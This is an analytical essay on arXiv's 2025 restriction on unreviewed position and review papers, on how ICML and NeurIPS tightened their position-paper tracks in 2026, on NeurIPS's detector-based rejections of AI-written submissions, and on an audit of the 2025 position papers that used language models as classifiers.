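Most of the papers in this dispute could reach readers without a conference because they were on arXiv, a free website where researchers share papers, usually before review. arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* on 31 October 2025 that its computer science category would now consider position papers and review articles, which survey existing research, only after a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them.

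According to 404 Media, arXiv said that language models had made it fast and easy to write papers without new results, and that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. It said its moderators could spend their time better on other submissions. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules, since it had previously taken such articles only at its discretion. Most of these reasons concern bad review articles, and arXiv offered much less evidence about position papers.

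*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates that authors used language models in 21.4 per cent of computer science review papers over three years and 14.0 per cent of other papers, which fits arXiv's account. But there are far more of the other papers, so they include an estimated 26,801 generated ones, compared with 4,783 among reviews. A ban on all review papers that had not been peer reviewed would therefore catch at most about 15 per cent of the generated papers. It would also affect nearly half the papers in the Computers and Society section, but only 3 per cent of those in Computer Vision. The study did not measure position papers separately. arXiv could reasonably answer that a moderator needs longer to judge whether an essay has substance than to check that a paper reports an experiment.

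Some of the public argument was based on misreadings of arXiv's rule. 404 Media had to correct an article that made the ban look much wider than it was, and a critic on X complained that arXiv would only take papers already accepted by journals, although conference acceptance also counts. *Pre-prints without peer review* (root, 2025) collected that complaint along with better ones. Davide Venturelli proposed a separate category for unreviewed position papers and reviews. Laurence Aitchison wondered whether the real problem was that Google Scholar counts citations from arXiv papers, and suggested a "pending" status. Another user called the rule "much needed" because people had been posting blog posts in paper templates.

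dw64 (2025) posted the announcement on the forum Hacker News, where one reader found arXiv's case extremely reasonable. Another, jruohonen, objected to a clause saying that workshop review is generally not rigorous enough to count. In jruohonen's view, specialised workshops now often review better than the big conferences, because workshop organisers are experts in a small field. That is at least plausible after a year in which a third of the NeurIPS track's reviewers failed to respond.

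The dispute continued a year later. In *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*, Prachee Avasthi (2026) accused champions of open science of "reaching for filters and gatekeeping" whenever AI made them nervous. By then arXiv had also limited everyone to two submissions a month, after receiving 40,363 submissions in September, twice as many as two years before. Avasthi disclosed that she had ranted to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and had it organise the post, which she then revised.

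*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) makes a more formal objection with a mathematical model of a field in which people rely on AI summaries of the literature. If reviewers reject too many dissenting papers, a summary of the published work will show a consensus that the reviewers created. An archive of unreviewed papers can correct this, because the summary can then include the dissenting papers too. arXiv gives up that advantage by requiring prior review for the papers most likely to contain dissent.

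The rule made acceptance by ICML or NeurIPS more valuable. Before it, an author could post a position paper on arXiv and find readers without a conference acceptance. *Levels of AGI* and *Gradual Disempowerment* were both public months before they appeared at ICML. Under the new rule, similar papers must be peer reviewed and accepted before arXiv will consider them, so a late decision also delays the preprint. NeurIPS rejected 456 of the 496 position papers it considered in 2025. Authors who had not already posted their rejected papers on arXiv now needed another conference or a journal to accept them first.

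Authors can still publish elsewhere. Stanford Libraries promptly offered Stanford authors its own repository, and a paper on AI risk can find plenty of readers on LessWrong. But machine learning researchers usually look on arXiv. The rule may help reviewing, since fewer reviewers will already have seen a submission. But it will also leave fewer rejected papers public, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge what the tracks turn away.

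## How the rules were tightened in 2026 and what an audit found

After arXiv tightened its rules, both conferences raised their standards for position papers in 2026. ICML asked for positions that were "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". It also discouraged nontechnical papers that "promote unsupported opinion", the kind critics accuse the track of accepting.

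A call to action became one of eight criteria for reviewers, meaning that a paper should make clear who ought to do what. Someone who wants ICML to ban test scores from closed models would have to say who checks the makers' disclosures, which would expose an unworkable plan early. But the criterion is a poor fit for some good papers. Huh and colleagues offered a conjecture about how networks represent the world and didn't ask anyone to change anything, so a reviewer using the 2026 list would probably have had to mark their paper down. Oddly, falsifiability appears in the introduction to the call but not among the eight criteria.

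NeurIPS also tightened its rules. Before submissions opened, its organisers said they would put more weight on how well authors argue, "not just the likelihood that a position will create discussion". In the call for papers, they warned that an urgent topic does not excuse a weak argument and that claims about machine learning systems need proper technical research behind them. Authors could still use evidence from any discipline, or reasoning alone. NeurIPS asked for papers that "invite discussion and refutation", which is a looser demand than ICML's because a reader can refute an argument by finding a bad step in it, without observing anything.

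### Can a claim about what ought to happen be falsified?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. "The test questions leaked into the training data" is falsifiable because somebody can check. "ICML should ban scores from closed models" is harder to falsify. Two researchers could agree on every fact about leaks and still disagree about the ban, because one cares more about openness and the other about having the best models discussed at the conference. Yang and colleagues make the related point that a reviewer assessing a claim about what the field should prioritise has to judge the long-run course of research, which is difficult to defend in a written review. On this view, ICML's requirement would rule out much of what the track was for, including the "value statement" that Wagstaff's 2024 guidance expressly allowed.

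The opposite answer is that claims about what people should do nearly always depend on facts. The proposed ban is based on the belief that leaks distort the scores. If somebody tested twenty closed models and found that removing the leaked questions left their ranking unchanged, the case for the ban would be much weaker. Yang and colleagues propose that every author name an observation or experiment that would undermine their paper's central claim.

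The second answer is right about most position papers, but it defends a weaker requirement than ICML's. The test on twenty models would undercut one argument for the ban, but anyone who thinks secrecy is wrong in itself could still support the ban. The weaker requirement may also exclude almost no papers, which would make it little help to reviewers choosing between them. In their audit, Yang and colleagues asked a language model whether it could think of at least one plausible observation that would refute each paper's claims, and it answered yes for all 191. Only one paper explicitly stated what would refute its thesis, so requiring authors to state this would at least demand something new.

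The position papers that ICML accepted in 2026 vary a good deal in how easily evidence could contradict them. One, by Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, argues that AI capabilities are not growing exponentially. They fitted an S-shaped curve to existing measurements and found that the point where growth starts to slow had already passed, a claim that newer measurements can contradict. Another, by Ted Fujimoto and a co-author, argues that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control. Historians can dispute its premise that arms control reduced past risks, but it is hard to say what observation would show that researchers have no such duty.

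In explaining their choice of prizes, the track's chairs, Dale Schuurmans and Jerry Zhu, praised the two best papers for framing neglected issues, supporting their main claims with clear evidence, considering alternatives and proposing practical action, according to *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They did not mention falsifiability either. The winner, by Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann, argues that censors could also use the methods researchers develop to align AI with human values.

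### NeurIPS rejects papers for AI-written text

NeurIPS received about 970 position papers in 2026, nearly 50 per cent more than the 657 that Engelhardt and Gorman reported for 2025. It planned to announce decisions on 24 September but does not appear to have published an acceptance rate by early December. The organisers had said they wanted acceptance rates to be more consistent across tracks, which would mean a large rise from 8 per cent in 2025. ICML's page of accepted papers does not include a total, and ICML does not seem to have published the number of submissions either.

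The NeurIPS call required human authors to write the final paper substantially themselves. They could use AI in their research, but in the text only for copy-editing "or similar peripheral changes", and they had to declare how they had used it. ICML let authors use language models to help with the writing as long as they took responsibility for the content. But Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that ICML could reject every paper by any author of a low-quality AI-generated submission.

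The NeurIPS track's chairs explained their reasons in a June blog post, *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*. They argued that AI text is often slick but can stray from what the authors meant, which leaves reviewers to do the checking (NeurIPS, 2026). They also saw little benefit in heavy use of AI for argumentative writing. This view has some merit, since the wording is a large part of a position paper's contribution, while an experiment is the same whoever describes it.

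To find violations, the chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector. It divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the estimate exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. Of the 969 submissions, 273 (28.2 per cent) scored 100. The share was 8.2 per cent for the 2025 position papers and 2.1 per cent for a sample from the 2026 NeurIPS track on evaluations and datasets. As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability held before ChatGPT came out. All of them scored below 50.

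Pangram might flag a long window because of a small part of it, so the chairs repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of submissions scoring 90 or more fell from 42.7 to 12.7 per cent. They used these smaller windows for their decisions:

| Score | Further condition | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | None | 77 | Rejection |
| 80 or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | 79 | Rejection |
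| 50 or more | The authors denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 | Rejection |
| 80 to 90 | None | 123 | Rejection unless the authors proved compliance |

The first three groups make up the 178 desk rejections, 18.4 per cent of submissions, and their authors normally could not appeal. Authors of the other 123 papers, 12.7 per cent of submissions, had until 15 June to supply a version history showing that they had developed the substance before using AI and had checked the AI's edits afterwards. If none of them had done so, the track would have lost 31 per cent of its submissions.

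In the third group, an author who truthfully declared no AI use faced a lower threshold for rejection than one who admitted using it. A paper with a score of 60 would be rejected if its author had declared no AI use, but would normally go to review if the author had admitted it. That is a sensible way to punish false declarations if the detector is right, but it is hardest on authors whose papers the detector misjudges. The weakness in the second group is that a co-author's other rejected paper is only indirect evidence about who wrote this one.

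Pulse Augur recorded that one rejected author, posting on Reddit as Asleep-Requirement13, called the detector "uncalibrated". To calibrate a detector for this purpose, the chairs would need to know how often each score is wrong for position papers. They did test it by taking a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers and having OpenAI's GPT 5.5 alter it in various ways, from proofreading to replacing it entirely. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden edits and none of the permissible ones.

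With only ten passages, though, the chairs' check could easily have missed a tendency to label polished human writing as AI. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested Pangram on thousands of peer reviews. It caught 98.3 per cent of the fully AI-generated reviews and flagged none that people had written unaided. But it also labelled as AI 3.1 per cent of the human reviews that a language model had only polished, which is the kind of help NeurIPS allowed. At that error rate, a test of ten polished passages would produce no false flags 73 per cent of the time (0.969 to the tenth power).

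Saha and colleagues don't think their result discredits the rejections. Their reviews averaged about 350 words, so 3.1 per cent is roughly the error rate for one window, and a full paper has many. If the errors were independent, the detector would almost never flag more than half of a paper that AI had only polished. But if it mistakes an author's style for a machine's, it may do so throughout the paper, and single-window reviews can't show how often that happens. Most of the rejections were probably correct, but nobody has a good estimate of how many were wrong.

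### What the audit found

In August 2026, Yang and colleagues published an audit of position papers from 2025, the year before these rules. They collected every such paper on OpenReview that had a readable PDF and at least one complete review, 191 in total (96 from ICML and 95 from NeurIPS). They had Google's Gemini 3 Pro classify each paper three times and used the majority answer.

Gemini labelled 143 papers, or 74.9 per cent, reformist, meaning that they propose adjusting an existing practice. It labelled 33, or 17.3 per cent, normative, meaning that they propose a direction the field is not pursuing. Eleven papers described the state of the field and four made predictions. The reformist share was higher at ICML, where 79.2 per cent of papers were reformist and 11.5 per cent normative, compared with 70.5 and 23.2 per cent at NeurIPS.

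Gemini also scored how closely each paper's thesis was tied to concrete supporting material. Pure argument got 0, a study whose outcome the thesis depends on got 4, and a released dataset or tool that others could build on got 5. The average was 3.08 and the most common score was 4. Only about one paper in eight had no identifiable supporting material, so the tracks don't appear to be full of unsupported opinion.

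Reviewers' ratings were almost unrelated to this score. The rank correlation was 0.042, where 1 would mean that papers with more concrete material always got higher ratings and 0 would mean that there was no such tendency. For 191 papers, the approximate 95 per cent interval is 0.042 ± 1.96/√188, or about −0.10 to 0.18, which rules out even a moderate link. At the top of the interval, the ranking by material would account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the ranking by rating. Reviewers may still have had a slight preference for or against concrete material.

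### How much weight the audit can bear

The interval allows for chance but not for errors in the score. When Yang and colleagues had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, repeat the scoring, it gave the same score as the first for only half the papers. Some of the disagreements may be only between a 3 and a 4, but the second model had access to the first model's answers and might have agreed less without them. Scoring errors usually pull correlations towards zero, so Yang and colleagues are too confident when they argue that a correlation this close to zero is safe from them. If the errors had halved the true correlation, the best estimate would still be only 0.08, but the top of the interval would be about 0.37, which is no longer negligible.

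The missing papers could have a similar effect. Because withdrawn papers are not public, the audit covers all 40 papers that NeurIPS accepted but only 55 of the 456 it rejected. If the withdrawn papers tended to have both thin support and low ratings, leaving them out would hide the link between support and ratings that Yang and colleagues were looking for. They acknowledge that withdrawals may have skewed the comparison between accepted and rejected papers.

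The labels for types of claim are more reliable. Gemini and Claude agreed on 85 per cent of them, and a human annotator who had not seen the models' answers agreed with Gemini on 81 per cent. But labelling every paper "reformist" would have matched Gemini on 75 per cent. If the annotator used the four labels in about the same proportions as Gemini, agreement beyond chance was a moderate 0.53 or so, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With only one annotator, nobody can tell whether the disagreements come from vague categories or from that person's habits.

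The wording of the categories may matter more. The audit's main text defines a reformist paper as one that adjusts or improves an existing practice, but the instructions to Gemini defined it as one that "proposes a specific method, practice, or institutional change". Under the second definition, a paper calling for a new institution could count as reformist just because its proposal was specific. Some of the 74.9 per cent may be such papers.

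Yang and colleagues also compared the 2025 papers with a few famous works that changed what researchers do, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that turned the field towards deep learning. They concluded that such works usually gave others something new to build on or test, and that comparatively few of the 2025 position papers did. The contrast is weaker than this conclusion suggests. They chose the works by hand, knowing that all of them had succeeded, so the comparison cannot show whether equally concrete papers also failed. Most of the works were engineering papers that would have gone to the main track. Gemini classified eight of them, four as reformist, four as descriptive and none as normative. It also classified three of the eight as measurement studies, already the most common kind of paper in the 2025 tracks.

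The audit does not show whether position papers lack rigour. The score for concrete material measures whether a study supports the thesis, not how good the study is, so a sloppy survey could get a 4 and a careful argument about what "privacy" means could get a 0. The audit found no link between this score and reviewers' ratings, but that could be because reviewers ignored evidence or because they judged the quality of the reasoning, which Gemini did not score. The audit also included no main-track papers, so even a perfect measure of rigour would not have shown that position papers are less rigorous than those.

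### Four proposals and three objections

Yang and colleagues want more papers that set a direction, but not fewer critiques. Their first proposal is a box on the submission form where authors say which of the four types of claim they are making. This would take almost no effort and would provide a check on Gemini's labels. The second is a sentence stating what would undermine the paper. The third is separate review criteria. Reviewers would ask whether the practice criticised in a reformist paper really fails, and whether the direction in a normative or predictive paper is specific enough to pursue and not already mainstream. The fourth is for the chairs to say in the call for papers that they particularly want new directions, testable predictions and positions that offer something to build on.

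On a ten-point scale, reviewers rated normative papers 0.25 higher than reformist ones at NeurIPS and 0.04 higher at ICML, differences small enough to be chance. The ratings therefore don't support a suspicion that is part of the reason for the separate criteria, that reviewers under time pressure prefer claims they can check and that authors write accordingly. If something discourages ambitious papers, it may well do so before review. Yang and colleagues suggest, for example, that hiring committees may dismiss a proposal for a new direction as speculation, and new criteria for reviewers would do little about that.

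They answer three opposing views. The first is that criticism has to come before a new direction, so a track full of criticism is healthy. They partly agree, since several of the famous works built on earlier critiques, but they doubt that new directions will follow unless somebody asks for them. A count from a single year can't settle this, because new directions might take longer to appear.

The second objection is that the categories are artificial, because a good paper often both criticises one benchmark and proposes another. Yang and colleagues concede this about the types of claim and rely instead on the kind of material a paper offers, where they think the gap remains. But the two models classified the material the same way for only 60 per cent of papers, which makes it a less reliable measure than the type of claim.

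The third objection is that machine learning is an engineering discipline that advances by refining existing work, and that asking for new directions will produce speculative essays nobody can act on. Yang and colleagues reply that they would hold such papers to the same standard of evidence, and that the field has advanced through both refinement and new directions. This objection is the hardest of the three to answer from their data, because only 33 of the papers they could see were normative and nobody has yet checked whether other researchers acted on them.
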